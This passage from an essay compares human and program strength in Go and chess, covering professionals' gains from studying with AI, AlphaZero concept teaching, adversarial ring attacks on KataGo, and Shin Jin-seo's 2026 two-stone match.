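All these studies use a program to judge the moves, which makes the scores harder to interpret. Leela Zero graded the moves in two of them, and professionals also studied with it. Any mistakes they learned from it would have raised their scores too. KataGo is a separate program, but it was built with similar methods and may favor some of the same moves.

The scores also reflect v^m, the value of a move when programs play the rest of the game, while a professional's results depend on v^h, its value when humans do. A player who copies a move that only a program can follow up correctly gets the top score for it but may lose the game.

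Shin and colleagues checked the measure in two ways in 2020. First, the winners of professional games had a smaller average gap than the losers, 3.43 points against 3.88. This gives the measure only limited support, because any judge that can tell who is ahead must find that the loser usually gave away more. Second, a 13-year-old professional had confessed to using a program in an online match. Her gap over the first 50 moves in that match was 1.02 points, compared with 2.35 in her other games. So the measure detects play that resembles a program's, but this doesn't show how much such play helps a human who has to finish the game alone.

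We can roughly convert the scores into points on the board. Each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so an improvement of 0.6 percentage points a move would add up to about 18 percentage points of winning chance against an opponent who had not improved. tuesdaybornwhale estimates that a one-point mistake early in the game often costs between 10 and 20 percentage points, so the whole improvement in the opening is worth one or two points on the board. Korea JoongAng Daily values Shin Jin-seo's two handicap stones at about 18 points, which makes the gain between a tenth and a fifth of a stone.

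Choi and colleagues found that professionals learned to make 0.15 to 0.5 fewer errors a game, where an error is a move that lowers the chance of winning by at least ten percentage points. By the same conversion, such an error early in a close game may lose only one point on the board. Most professionals wouldn't call that a blunder, and many wouldn't notice it.

A one-point lead also improves a person's chance of winning much less than a program's. On tuesdaybornwhale's computer, raising komi from 6.5 to 7.5 increases White's chance of winning from 44 to 60 per cent. When Japanese professionals raised it from 5.5 to 6.5, Black's share of wins fell only from 51.9 to 50.6 per cent. The two changes are not exactly equivalent, and the Japanese difference is uncertain by about a percentage point either way, but the effect among professionals is still far smaller. Programs of equal strength can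 often hold a one-point lead to the end, while professionals make many mistakes that lose more than a point.

Combined, these figures imply that a professional with the new opening habits would win perhaps one or two more games in a hundred against an otherwise equal player with the old ones. This supports tuesdaybornwhale's view that the improvement matters little for results. It also helps explain why the old habits lasted, since it would take thousands of games to detect even their combined disadvantage.

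Park Jung-sang's remark implied that Shin Jin-seo gained a stone or more from years of study with the programs, which is far more than this estimate. If Park is right, Shin has improved much more than the average professional, or most of his improvement is in his play after the opening.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to chess champions

Researchers who work from game records can't control what the players have seen. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) chose what to teach players and then tested them on new positions. They looked for ideas in AlphaZero's chess that people lacked, setting aside any advantage it gets from computing power alone, so their question is close to asking whether chess experts have blind spots.

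They began with the network's activations, which are the numbers its internal units produce when it evaluates a position. They assumed that an idea corresponds to a direction in the space of these numbers, so that positions lie further along the direction when the idea is more strongly present. To find such directions, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's tree search preferred with lines that it had considered and rejected. Let z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ be the activations after t moves of the preferred and the rejected line. They looked for the vector v with the smallest sum of absolute values such that

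v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t

The preferred plan has to score higher by some margin, or a vector of zeros would qualify. Keeping the sum small makes most entries of v zero, so v picks out a few features that set the preferred plan apart. When a plan was good because it avoided something, the researchers reversed the inequality.

They searched for these plans in positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves, because ideas that AlphaZero learned late in training seemed more likely to be new to people. Many candidates would still be familiar, since *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* had already found strong correspondences between human chess concepts and the network's activations. Others would apply to only one position, so the researchers used two filters.

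The first test was whether each candidate idea could be taught. The researchers collected positions that illustrated the idea and found an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20 per cent of them. They trained this student on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they also trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This test removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. For those that passed, training on a small set of positions could bring the student to a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of self-play training to reach.

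The second filter was for novelty. The researchers tested whether they could reconstruct a candidate's vector more accurately from activations in AlphaZero's own games than from activations in grandmasters' games. They dropped 27.1 per cent of the remaining candidates, which left fewer than one in 50 of the original set. An idea that passes this filter is less typical of the games people play, but a grandmaster may still be familiar with it and seldom think it appropriate, much as Go professionals knew the shape of Move 37.

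One of the surviving ideas is to provoke a small weakness and exploit it much later. In one position, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, tempting Black to attack it with a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance left Black's king exposed. A few moves later, White could give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position, whereas the same sacrifice would have lost if the pawn had not advanced.

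Four grandmasters took part, all current or former world champions. Each first solved four puzzles for each of three or four ideas. They then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's best lines, without names or explanations for the ideas. Finally, they solved new puzzles based on the same ideas. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Change in percentage points |
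|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

The paper reports a gain of 6 points for the fourth grandmaster, but its own counts give 9. Together, the four grandmasters solved 25 per cent of the puzzles before the lesson and 47 per cent after it. Their scores improved on eight of the 13 ideas, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

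Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per idea with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain seven standard errors above zero. But their counts are inconsistent with such a small error. If scores improved on eight ideas, got worse on two and rose by 11 puzzles in total, the standard error must be at least 0.3, and the gain is less than three standard errors above zero. That would still be unlikely to occur by luck alone. Individual players' gains mean very little, however. The first grandmaster improved most, but had solved nothing in the first round and so could only stay level or improve.

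The experiment had no control group, so we don't know whether the ideas caused the improvement. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, although the researchers divided the puzzles at random. The grandmasters may also have learned only that these puzzles tended to have strange solutions. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but argue that players this strong look for non-obvious moves anyway. They could have tested it by showing some grandmasters random positions from AlphaZero's games, as they did with the student network, and then giving them the same final puzzles.

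Whichever explanation is right, a few lessons could not have made a world champion calculate much faster. If the grandmasters really improved, they must have started to consider or value moves they had previously passed over. Even if they learned no new idea and only stopped dismissing moves that looked unnatural, they would still have been missing good moves that experts were able to recognise. The researchers similarly suggest that people form early biases about which ideas belong in which positions, while AlphaZero built its own associations from self-play.

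But the method favours ideas that are easy to teach, because the researchers kept only those that a weaker network could learn from a small set of examples. Even after the lesson, the grandmasters missed more than half of the puzzles. After seeing one solution, a grandmaster called it a "very nice idea which is hard to spot". The experiment gives some evidence that the best humans can learn ideas from AlphaZero's play, but it doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's superiority comes from those ideas.

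## Where the programs themselves fail to look

Strong programs overlook good moves too. In the fourth game of the 2016 match, which Lee Sedol won, he wedged a stone between two of AlphaGo's in the centre of the board. AlphaGo's network gave this move, Move 78, a prior probability of about one in 10,000, as low as Move 37's, so the search had probably explored very little of what would follow. Hassabis wrote during the game that AlphaGo's mistake was its reply, and that its estimate of its own chances stayed near 70 per cent until around move 87, when the estimate fell sharply.

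The low prior can't be the whole explanation. Once the wedge was on the board, AlphaGo could use its entire search to choose a reply, and it still replied badly. It must also have misjudged some of the moves or positions that came next. One game doesn't show how common such mistakes are, but researchers have since trained programs to look for them.

### Why self-play leaves gaps

During self-play, a program learns only from positions that its own moves lead to. If it rarely forms a certain shape, it gets little practice in judging that shape and few bad results to correct its mistakes. Professionals had a similar problem when they all ended the 3-3 invasion with the same needless exchanges, but it is worse in self-play because both players use the same network and so always share habits.

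Let d(s) be the share of training positions that are of type s, and let e(s) be the network's average error in judging them. Training reduces the overall error:

Σ d(s) × e(s)

An opponent looking for a weakness needs only one type of position that it can bring about and where e(s) is large, even if d(s) is tiny. Suppose a shape decides one self-play game in 10,000 and the network misjudges it every time. Fixing the error would save at most one game in 10,000. A refinement that wins one more ordinary game in 200 gains at least 50 times as many, so training will favour the refinement if the network can't easily learn both.

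Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) note in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that idealised versions of self-play provably converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. They set out to find how far a real program falls short of that.

### An opponent trained to beat KataGo

Wang and colleagues trained an attacker solely to beat one version of KataGo, which stayed fixed during training. The attacker started with random settings and played repeatedly against KataGo. It trained only on its own turns, because the aim was to exploit KataGo, not to imitate it. Its tree search resembled AlphaGo Zero's, except that it used KataGo's own network to choose moves at KataGo's turns. The search therefore looked for moves that would work against KataGo, even if a better opponent could easily refute them.

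A player that starts with random moves would lose almost every game to a strong version of KataGo and learn very slowly. The researchers therefore trained it first against early, weak versions, then against stronger ones, and finally against the strongest version with increasing amounts of search.

Their first successful attacker tricked KataGo, playing without search, into passing too early and letting the game end. KataGo seemed to be far ahead, but the strict scoring rules for computer Go gave it no points for areas that still contained a few hopeless enemy stones. The researchers blocked this trick by forbidding KataGo to pass while it could still affect the result, then trained another attacker.

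The new attacker found a much more interesting weakness, using about 14 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, explains that the attacker builds a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it. KataGo's stones form a ring, which the attacker then surrounds from outside. KataGo has many chances to save its stones but doesn't take them, and the attacker captures the whole ring. For most of the game, KataGo typically puts its chance of winning above 99 per cent, and it often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

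Wang and colleagues tested the attacker with 600 visits a move against KataGo with different amounts of search:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The researchers estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans with 4,096 visits a move. Increasing its search more than 2,000-fold, to 10 million visits, helped, but it still lost most games to the attacker, which loses to amateurs. At that setting, each move takes over an hour on a good home computer.

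Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the method by studying the attacker's games. Pelrine then won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, without computer help during play. Pelrine even won after giving the program nine handicap stones, enough for a human professional to beat practically anyone. By contrast, Shin Jin-seo received two handicap stones when he won his 2026 match.

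### Why a ring misleads the network

The empty points next to a string of stones are its liberties, and the opponent captures the string by filling the last one. When two groups surround each other, the result often depends on which side runs out of liberties first. In the 2023 online discussion *Go has been un-solved*, KataGo's creator, David Wu, suggested that the network miscounts the liberties of a ring of stones.

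KataGo used a convolutional network, in which each layer mostly passes information between neighbouring points. It could count a long string's liberties by adding them up from one stone to the next. If the string forms a ring, this method can count the same liberties twice, which makes a group in danger look safe. Wu found that the misjudgement went away when he broke the ring, even if the inner group remained surrounded.

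Wu also estimated that large rings in danger arise naturally in fewer than one game in 1,000, so a more complicated way of counting would seldom help in training. But rarity alone doesn't fully explain the failure. Even if such a ring appeared in only one game in 10,000, AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million training games would have contained about 490 of them. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu says people can often understand the idea after a few examples, while networks seem to need examples of nearly every variation.

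### Attempts to remove the weakness

In December 2022, Wu began starting 0.08 per cent of KataGo's self-play games from positions with dangerous rings, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a per cent. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of its 50 games against a version with only 32 visits a move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47 per cent of its games against the same version with 4,096 visits a move, still by capturing rings.

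Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested Wu's defence again after KataGo had received more than twice as much of this special training. They also tried two defences of their own. In one, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced the convolutional network with a transformer, which can combine information from distant points directly. They then trained new attackers against each program:

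| Program | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27 per cent figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, the team's summary of the work. We can't infer that KataGo became easier to beat between December and May, because a different attacker played the later version. But every defended program lost a large share of its games to an attacker that weak human players could beat.

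The defences did make attacks harder. Tseng and colleagues trained another attacker against the nine-round version, with less than 5 per cent of the computation used to train that version. The attacker won 81 per cent of games when KataGo had 512 visits a move, but only 4 per cent when it had 4,096. The defended versions also beat nearly all the attackers they had trained against, but they failed against new variations that humans find no harder to handle, such as a longer ring or a smaller group inside it.

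One attacker found a weakness that doesn't involve rings. KataGo lets it capture two stones, apparently predicting that it can take one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. This "gift" attack won 91 per cent of games against the December 2023 version with 512 visits. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, Wu points out that the rule almost never affects the best move and similar shapes are usually harmless. His best guess is that the network overgeneralised from those harmless cases. Its predictions for these positions didn't vary when he changed the rule.

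The transformer's defeat shows that the problem is not limited to convolutional networks. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that meets only opponents who reason as it does may settle on a flawed way of judging groups. But Ju, Wu and colleagues (*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, 2025) found the same weakness in a convolutional network they trained on a million human games, without self-play. Using 24 of the games from Wang and colleagues, they put the chance of a successful attack at 70 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for a network that mixed convolutional and transformer layers.

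Design therefore matters, but the weakness can arise without self-play. Human players rarely form dangerous rings either, so a network trained on their games also has few examples to learn from. In both human games and self-play, the players are trying to play well, and good players have little reason to create these positions.

The weakness has shrunk since 2022, but nobody has found a general fix. In the podcast interview that Go Magic adapted, Wu said that KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong. He still considers the underlying problem unsolved, because a ring can combine with so many other features that some combinations will always be missing from training. In April 2026, the KataGo project began generating its training games with a new, larger network. The win rates above are for versions from May 2024 or earlier, so they don't measure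 how often the current version would lose.

### How a superhuman player can have a simple weakness

The weakness that the ring attack exposes resembles a human blind spot because recognising the danger takes little calculation and players who trained separately share the error. Wu tested three other programs, Leela Zero, ELF and MiniGo, and found that they also badly misjudged rings. KataGo often failed to detect the danger to its ring even with 10 million visits. It needed many more training games to improve, whereas professionals could leave out the last exchanges of the 3-3 invasion as soon as someone pointed them out.

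None of this makes the programs weaker than people in ordinary games. If dangerous rings arise naturally in fewer than one game in 1,000, a program that misjudges all of them will lose less than 0.1 per cent of its games as a result. Chess programs have a similar weakness with fortresses, which are defences that cannot be broken. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* shows a fortress that a person can recognise as a draw but Stockfish evaluates as a win. Yet Stockfish's rating is over 800 points above the human record. A commenter explains that its developers test every change by playing versions of the program against each other, and that detecting fortresses has not added enough strength in these games to justify the extra complexity.

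People had apparently missed these weaknesses too. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals and amateurs studied with it, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody exploited the weaknesses before their attackers did. A machine discovered the ring attack, and people could use it once they had seen it. The attacker found what ordinary self-play had missed because it was rewarded for something different.

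We can't say whether professionals have fewer weaknesses of this kind, because nobody can give them the same test. An attacker would have to play a professional an enormous number of times while the professional learned nothing. A person would soon notice a trick that kept beating them, whereas KataGo's network stays the same until someone retrains it. Learning during play gives people some protection, even if they start with just as many weaknesses.

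### A problem from 1713

Another way to look for gaps is to give a program a position its own games would never reach. In 1713, Inoue Dosetsu Inseki, head of one of Japan's four Go houses, compiled the problem collection *Igo Hatsuyoron*. Its Problem 120 is often considered the hardest Go problem ever composed. It starts from a partly filled board with unusual shapes and huge groups racing to capture each other, and an early choice can affect the result 100 moves later.

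Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run*, a post by Wu about KataGo's early development, reports that all earlier programs failed almost completely to understand the problem. So did KataGo's June 2019 version. The problem's shapes caused the programs to miss key moves, and what the programs had learned from ordinary fights was not precise enough. The website Igo Hatsuyōron 120 (2019) compares the programs to patients who remember the distant past but can't form new memories. A person who works through one variation understands the next one better, but a program's network doesn't change during a search.

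Wu then trained KataGo on the problem for a week. About 70 per cent of its self-play games started from the problem or from variations of it, including many that people had already analysed. He did not tell the program which moves people thought best. Towards the end of the week, KataGo rediscovered the *guzumi*, one of the strangest moves human analysts had found. It also suggested three new moves along the main line. In the best human solution, Black won by three points, but after the new moves KataGo predicted that White would win by one or two.

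In the online discussion *KataGo @ Igo Hatsuyoron 120*, Friday9i describes a longer project that followed. Friday9i trained KataGo on the problem for 11 months, mostly on two graphics cards. Thomas Redecker, an amateur who had studied the problem for many years, checked each new version for misjudgements and supplied positions that exposed them. KataGo played against itself from those positions until it evaluated them correctly, and then Redecker looked for more errors.

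The main line for the Go problem Igo Hatsuyôron 120, reached in February 2022, runs 205 moves and ends with White ahead by one point, or by two if White had already captured a stone before the problem begins. According to *Igo Hatsuyôron 120*, KataGo found this line in less than four months, and seven more months of training did not change it. In *The Non-Main-Semeai Solutions* (2026), Redecker reports that another network, trained very differently, gives the same result. He also describes several other lines that seem to lead to the same score. This is strong evidence for the solution but not a proof, because both networks could have overlooked the same move.

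More search was no substitute for the special training. Redecker analysed one variation that KataGo had apparently hardly studied, and found mistakes in about half of a series of games it played against itself. Igo Hatsuyôron 120 (2021) says that giving the program more search didn't reliably reduce these mistakes. KataGo Opening Books' *8x8 Highlights and Discoveries* warns that even on an 8 by 8 board, millions of visits may not correct the evaluation of some complicated positions.

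The human analysts had discovered the *guzumi* before KataGo did, and they knew which positions were worth exploring. Once KataGo trained on those positions, it found improvements that the analysts had missed during years of study. Most of these improvements probably required superhuman calculation, but KataGo could find them only after people had chosen the positions for it to train on.

### Training players to differ

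A program could also explore more widely without such help if its designers rewarded it for variety. Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023), in *Diversifying AI*, tried this with a team of AlphaZero chess players. All the players share one network, and an extra input tells it which player's moves to produce. One player is trained only to win. The others receive a combined reward:

reward = λ × result + (1 − λ) × difference

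Here λ sets how much winning counts. The difference term rewards a player for putting its pieces on different squares from the ones its most similar teammate tends to use. This bonus falls to zero once the two players differ by a chosen amount, so that training then favors winning over ever stranger moves.

The players developed different styles, and varied more in where they put their kings, how they arranged their pawns and which openings they preferred. On five sets of difficult puzzles, the team clearly outperformed a single AlphaZero. It even solved some of the Penrose positions, which are known to be hard for chess programs.

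One of the team's scores counts a puzzle as solved if any player solves it, which gives the team several attempts. Zahavy and colleagues point out that nobody could use this method in a real game, because it requires knowing the solution in advance. But they found that varied teams solved more puzzles than uniform ones, so the extra attempts don't explain the whole advantage. The player trained only to win also did better than the ordinary AlphaZero, which suggests it benefited from sharing a network with players that explored other positions.

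Variety helped in complete games as well as in puzzles, even though AlphaZero was already far stronger than any human, but the gains were modest. The best individual player was 30 Elo points stronger than AlphaZero. With a method for choosing among its players, the team was 50 points stronger, enough to score about 57 per cent against AlphaZero. The team's advantage came partly from different players specialising in different openings.

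Rewarding variety helped, which suggests that ordinary self-play had not already tried every useful strategy. AlphaZero examines far more positions than a grandmaster and learns from millions of games, but it can still settle on one good way to play and neglect others. Professional communities have many teachers and styles, and sometimes benefit from that variety, as Japanese players did when they adopted the Chinese opening. Nobody has measured whether a profession tries a greater range of strategies than a program does over its whole training. But Go programs became superhuman while still losing to a strategy that people can easily learn, so their strength is poor evidence that they have tried a greater range than we have.

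## How far the programs stand above humans and below perfect play

Programs vulnerable to the ring attack still beat every professional in ordinary even games. Their lead can look enormous in Elo points, which depend on the share of games won, but much smaller in handicap stones.

### Elo points and points on the board

If one player's rating is d Elo points above another's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

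E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a draw counts as half a win. A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64 per cent, and a lead of 400 gives 91 per cent. The formula uses only results, so it measures how reliably one player beats another, not how much better the moves are.

Going by the winning percentages given earlier, one extra point of komi is worth 112 Elo points on tuesdaybornwhale's computer but only about 9 among Japanese professionals.

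To compare handicaps with Elo, we need to know what a handicap stone is worth. antti (2020), in *Table*, explains why the traditional numbers mislead. In a one-stone handicap, the weaker player simply takes Black and White gets no komi. That is worth about seven points, which is only half the value of a move: if Black passed on the first turn, a seven-point advantage would become a seven-point disadvantage. Each further stone is worth a whole move. If k is the fair komi, a handicap of n stones is therefore worth about

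V(n) = (n − ½) × 2k

If k is 7, two stones are worth 21 points and three are worth 35. antti looked for the komi at which KataGo evaluated each handicap as even, and got 21.5 and 35. When antti had instead read off KataGo's estimate of the score, the figures were 17.9 and 30.8. Two stones could be worth from 18 to 21 points, depending on the method.

According to Okun, who reported from AlphaGo's match with Ke Jie in China, David Silver of DeepMind said in May 2017 that the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol could give three stones to the version that beat Fan Hui, and that Master could give three stones to the Lee Sedol version. DeepMind's Elo ratings are 3,144 for the Fan Hui version, 3,739 for the Lee Sedol version and 4,858 for Master.

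| Players compared | Difference on the board | Difference in Elo | Elo per board point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese professionals | 1 point of komi | 9 | 9 |
| AlphaGo: Fan Hui and Lee Sedol versions | 3 stones, or 35 points | 595 | 17 |
| AlphaGo: Lee Sedol version and Master | 3 stones, or 35 points | 1,119 | 32 |
| KataGo on a home computer | 1 point of komi | 112 | 112 |

These figures are rough. The one for professionals could easily be half as large or nearly twice as large, and Silver warned that the gaps in stones between programs may not convert to human handicaps. Professionals at the event suggested this might be because AlphaGo played slackly when it was ahead, so a version with three extra stones might let its opponent catch up. But the trend makes sense, because a single point decides more games when players make fewer mistakes.

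Close to perfect play, Elo is no longer a reliable measure of how much worse one player is than another. Suppose that komi makes Go exactly level and that a program plays perfectly except for losing one point in every game. It would lose every game to a perfect opponent, so the Elo gap would be infinite, although the program was only one point worse. In chess, a small rating gap may instead hide many inferior moves, because a player can make several small mistakes and still draw with a perfect opponent.

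The winning margin isn't a reliable measure either, because AlphaGo tried to maximise its chance of winning and would give up points for safety. It beat Ke Jie by only half a point in the first game of their match, but that is very little evidence of how much stronger it was. Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019), in *SAI*, trained a program to aim for high scores instead. It became superhuman on a 9 by 9 board and could play with a handicap in stones or in points. With such a program, one could measure the gap much more finely than in whole stones, by adjusting the handicap a point at a time until the games were even.

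### Shin Jin-seo's match with KataGo

The best recent evidence on the gap between people and programs comes from Shin Jin-seo's three games against KataGo in Seoul in July 2026. Shin started each game with two stones on the board. He had five hours, then 30 seconds a move, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds. KataGo ran on four consumer graphics cards. Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) reports that the program had to stop calculating while Shin was thinking.

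Few people expected Shin to win the series. In *인류 최강 신진서, '2점 접바둑'으로 '최강 AI' 이길까*, a Korean preview of the match, 박 reports that Shin told reporters he had never won a two-stone game against a program before the organisers invited him. An official of the Korea Baduk Association said in the same article that other professionals could not hold out against KataGo with three stones and sometimes lost with four. The Korea Times reports that some analysts thought even the best humans might need six stones. Son reports that Shin chose two because he thought three would give him the advantage.

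The broadcasters' estimate put Shin 18.5 points ahead at the start. Subtracting the final margins shows how much of that lead he lost:

| Game | Result for Shin | Moves | Points lost from the starting lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 July | Resigned when 28.8 points behind | 245 | About 47 |
| 19 July | Won by 4.5 points | 290 | 14 |
| 21 July | Won by 11.5 points | 221 | 7 |

In the first game, Shin was ahead until he tried to split two of White's groups with move 103. KataGo then found a vital point in his lower-right corner and captured five stones. He gambled on a last fight at the top of the board and fell further behind. The 47-point margin therefore includes points he lost on desperate moves after the game was already decided, and it overstates the difference in skill.

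In the second game, Shin deliberately left KataGo less of the board to work with by choosing the more complicated version of a joseki he had studied. After 53 moves, about a quarter of the board was settled. Honinbo Shusai had defended the old openings in the 1930s for much the same reason. Shin had resolved to avoid fighting, but he then cut through a large White group in the centre. His estimated chance of winning dropped to 89 per cent at one point, according to International Business Times. Before the match he had said that anything under 98 per cent in the first half of a game would be a danger sign.

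Shin kept the third game quiet. KataGo opened on a 3-4 point, as it often had in his practice games, and he knew a reply that had worked very well for him. He spent two minutes and 25 seconds on his first move and chose a different reply. Kyunghyang Shinmun's *2분25초나 걸린 ‘신’의 첫수, 최강 카타고 허를 찔렀다* quotes him as saying that KataGo probably knew the resulting opening but he did not. He got a solid position without falling behind in territory, and no account of the game puts his winning chances below 95 per cent.

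Shin lost the second game by 14 points, about the value of one move, and the third by seven, about the value of moving first. He played roughly 145 moves in the second game and 110 in the third, so on average each of his moves was worse than KataGo's by a tenth of a point or less. There are good reasons to think the margins don't measure skill directly, but if they did, this difference would be remarkably small.

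A player with a large lead can give up points for safety. Park Jung-sang, who commentated on the third game, said that Shin knowingly accepted a small loss in the upper right to keep the position simple, according to Segye Ilbo's *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다*. Shin therefore gave up some of the seven points deliberately. He said he could not expect to win an even game by defending, and would have to return to his usual fighting style to create chances.

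Shin thought KataGo was furthest ahead in fighting. In the Korean preview by 박, he gave himself less than a 10 per cent chance, even with two stones, if a battle broke out mid-game, but 60 to 70 per cent or more if he could reach a quiet endgame. These are one player's guesses, and he won the second game despite a battle, but they are consistent with the studies of professional play. Everything professionals learned about the opening was worth one or two points on the board, while Shin needed a head start of about 18. Most of the gap must come from later in the game, where positions are new and calculation matters more.

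KataGo may also not have made full use of its superiority. A strong human who is behind looks for a move that is hard to answer, even if it will probably fail against correct play. Shin said that KataGo did not take such risks. NOWnews' *人類的逆襲！圍棋世界第一申真諝2：1逆轉擊敗最強AI「KataGo」* adds his explanation that the program sometimes knew too much, so it avoided difficult positions and lost the last game without a large fight. A simpler explanation is that KataGo's training does not teach it what people find hard. In some of its self-play games, one side gets up to eight times as much search as the other and learns to seek positions where less search leads to mistakes, but those are the mistakes of a weaker copy of itself.

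Three games are also a very small sample. Chosun Ilbo reports that Shin had put his chance of beating KataGo at about 10 per cent. If that had been right for each game, his chance of winning at least two of the three would have been less than 3 per cent, so he was probably too pessimistic. But two wins in three are consistent with any true chance from about 9 to 99 per cent. He had also spent months preparing for KataGo, which had not been prepared for him. After the match he said he still could not be confident of beating it consistently with two stones. For a future match he suggested keeping the two stones but giving KataGo two or three points. The same moves would still have won him both games with that handicap.

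Professionals had done worse with two stones eight years earlier. In January 2018 Fine Art, a program from the Chinese company Tencent, gave Ke Jie two stones and beat him in 77 moves. It won 30 of its 34 two-stone games against professionals that month, according to the International Go Federation's *Two stones! Fine Art defeated Ke Jie 9P*. Those games were online and against many different players, so we can't tell how much of Shin's better result came from his talent, his preparation or his long thinking time.

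Comparisons between programs make the gap look larger. Chosun Ilbo says that the AlphaGo of 2016 would need three stones for an even game with today's KataGo. If handicaps between programs carried over to games against humans, Shin, who needs about two stones, would be stronger than the program that beat Lee Sedol 4–1. He may be, after ten years of studying with programs. But it is just as likely that Silver's warning applies, and that a three-stone gap between programs corresponds to a smaller gap between a program and a person.

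### Starting without a knight or a queen

Chess also has handicaps, in which the stronger side starts without a pawn or a piece. In January 2016 the program Komodo played four games against the American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura, giving him various small advantages, such as an extra pawn. Komodo won one and drew three. In 2020 it started each game without a knight against the Australian grandmaster David Smerdon and lost 5–1.

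The team behind Leela Chess Zero later trained versions of their program for these games. A player who is a piece ahead usually wants to exchange the remaining pieces, because the extra piece then counts for more. These versions learned to avoid exchanges and keep the position complicated. They have beaten grandmasters in fast games while starting without a knight, and strong amateurs while starting without a queen. Grandmasters with enough time to think can still expect to win with an extra queen.

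Giving knight or queen odds changes the objective result of the game as well as its difficulty. An extra queen certainly wins with correct play, so Leela can succeed only if the opponent makes mistakes. How much material it can give therefore depends as much on the opponent's errors as on its own accuracy. It also depends on the clock, because people make more mistakes when they have less time.

The progress from Komodo to Leela suggests that a program could give Shin more than the two stones KataGo can. Leela did well partly because it was trained to play from losing positions. A Go program trained on millions of human games to predict which problems people fail to solve might give professionals more stones than KataGo can, even if it were no closer to perfect play.

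### Games in which we know the ceiling

Perfect play limits how strong a program can become. The gap between the best humans and perfect play varies greatly from game to game. In noughts and crosses there is no gap, because an attentive child can draw against anyone.

Checkers, or draughts on an 8 by 8 board, is much harder, but one person came very close to perfect play. Marion Tinsley, an American mathematician, lost only seven games between 1950 and his death in 1995. Two of those losses came in a 1992 match against Chinook, a program from the University of Alberta. Tinsley won four games, and the other 33 were draws. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer, who led the Chinook project, and his colleagues proved that checkers is a draw if both sides play perfectly. They worked out the result of every position with ten or fewer pieces, about 39 trillion positions, and then searched from the start of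 the game until they reached positions whose results they knew.

Even a perfect player could therefore beat Tinsley only when he made a mistake. His record of losses may understate how often he erred, because human opponents can fail to punish an error. Chinook beat him twice in 39 games, while all his human opponents together managed five wins in 45 years. But a perfect player that beat him at Chinook's rate and drew the other games would have scored only 52.6 per cent, a lead of 18 Elo points. However intelligent a player was, it could have gained a large rating advantage over Tinsley only by making him err more often.

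In chess endgames, by contrast, programs have found the correct result of every position with up to seven pieces by working backwards from every checkmate. For more than a century, experts believed that a knight could draw against two bishops from a certain defensive position. In 1983 Ken Thompson, a computer scientist at Bell Labs, used a computer to show that the bishops generally win, although it can take 66 moves. Some positions with seven pieces take more than 500 moves to win, and nobody can explain the purpose of most of those moves.

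In the late 1970s Thompson had also let the grandmaster Walter Browne try to win with a queen against a rook, which textbooks treated as a standard win. Browne had 50 moves against a computer that defended perfectly. He failed, studied the endgame, tried again and won on the fiftieth move. The textbooks were right that the queen wins, but they had not prepared players for the best defence. Browne learned to beat it, but no human is likely to learn a 500-move win.

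People did much better in checkers than in chess endgames with four or five pieces, even though checkers starts with 24. A checkers player in a slightly worse position can usually still draw, and the best players had studied the common openings for generations. A chess player trying to win an endgame may have to find the only winning move many times in a row. The size of a game is therefore a poor guide by itself to how far people are from perfect play.

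In Go, we know the result of perfect play only on small boards. Erik van der Werf proved by computer in 2002 that Black can take every point on a 5 by 5 board, as human players already believed. On a 7 by 7 board, human analysts came within one point of what is probably the right score after decades of work. But they had years to study a single starting position, while a player in a real game has seconds or minutes for each new one.

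In KataGo's analysis of the 7 by 7 board, White apparently has 12 equally good moves in one position under Chinese rules. Other positions have only one correct move. In one of them, White should answer a slide along the edge with another slide, because the natural-looking block loses a point. KataGo's initial evaluations were sometimes wrong, and a program that makes mistakes on a board with 49 intersections is very unlikely to play perfectly on one with 361.

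### How many stones from perfect play?

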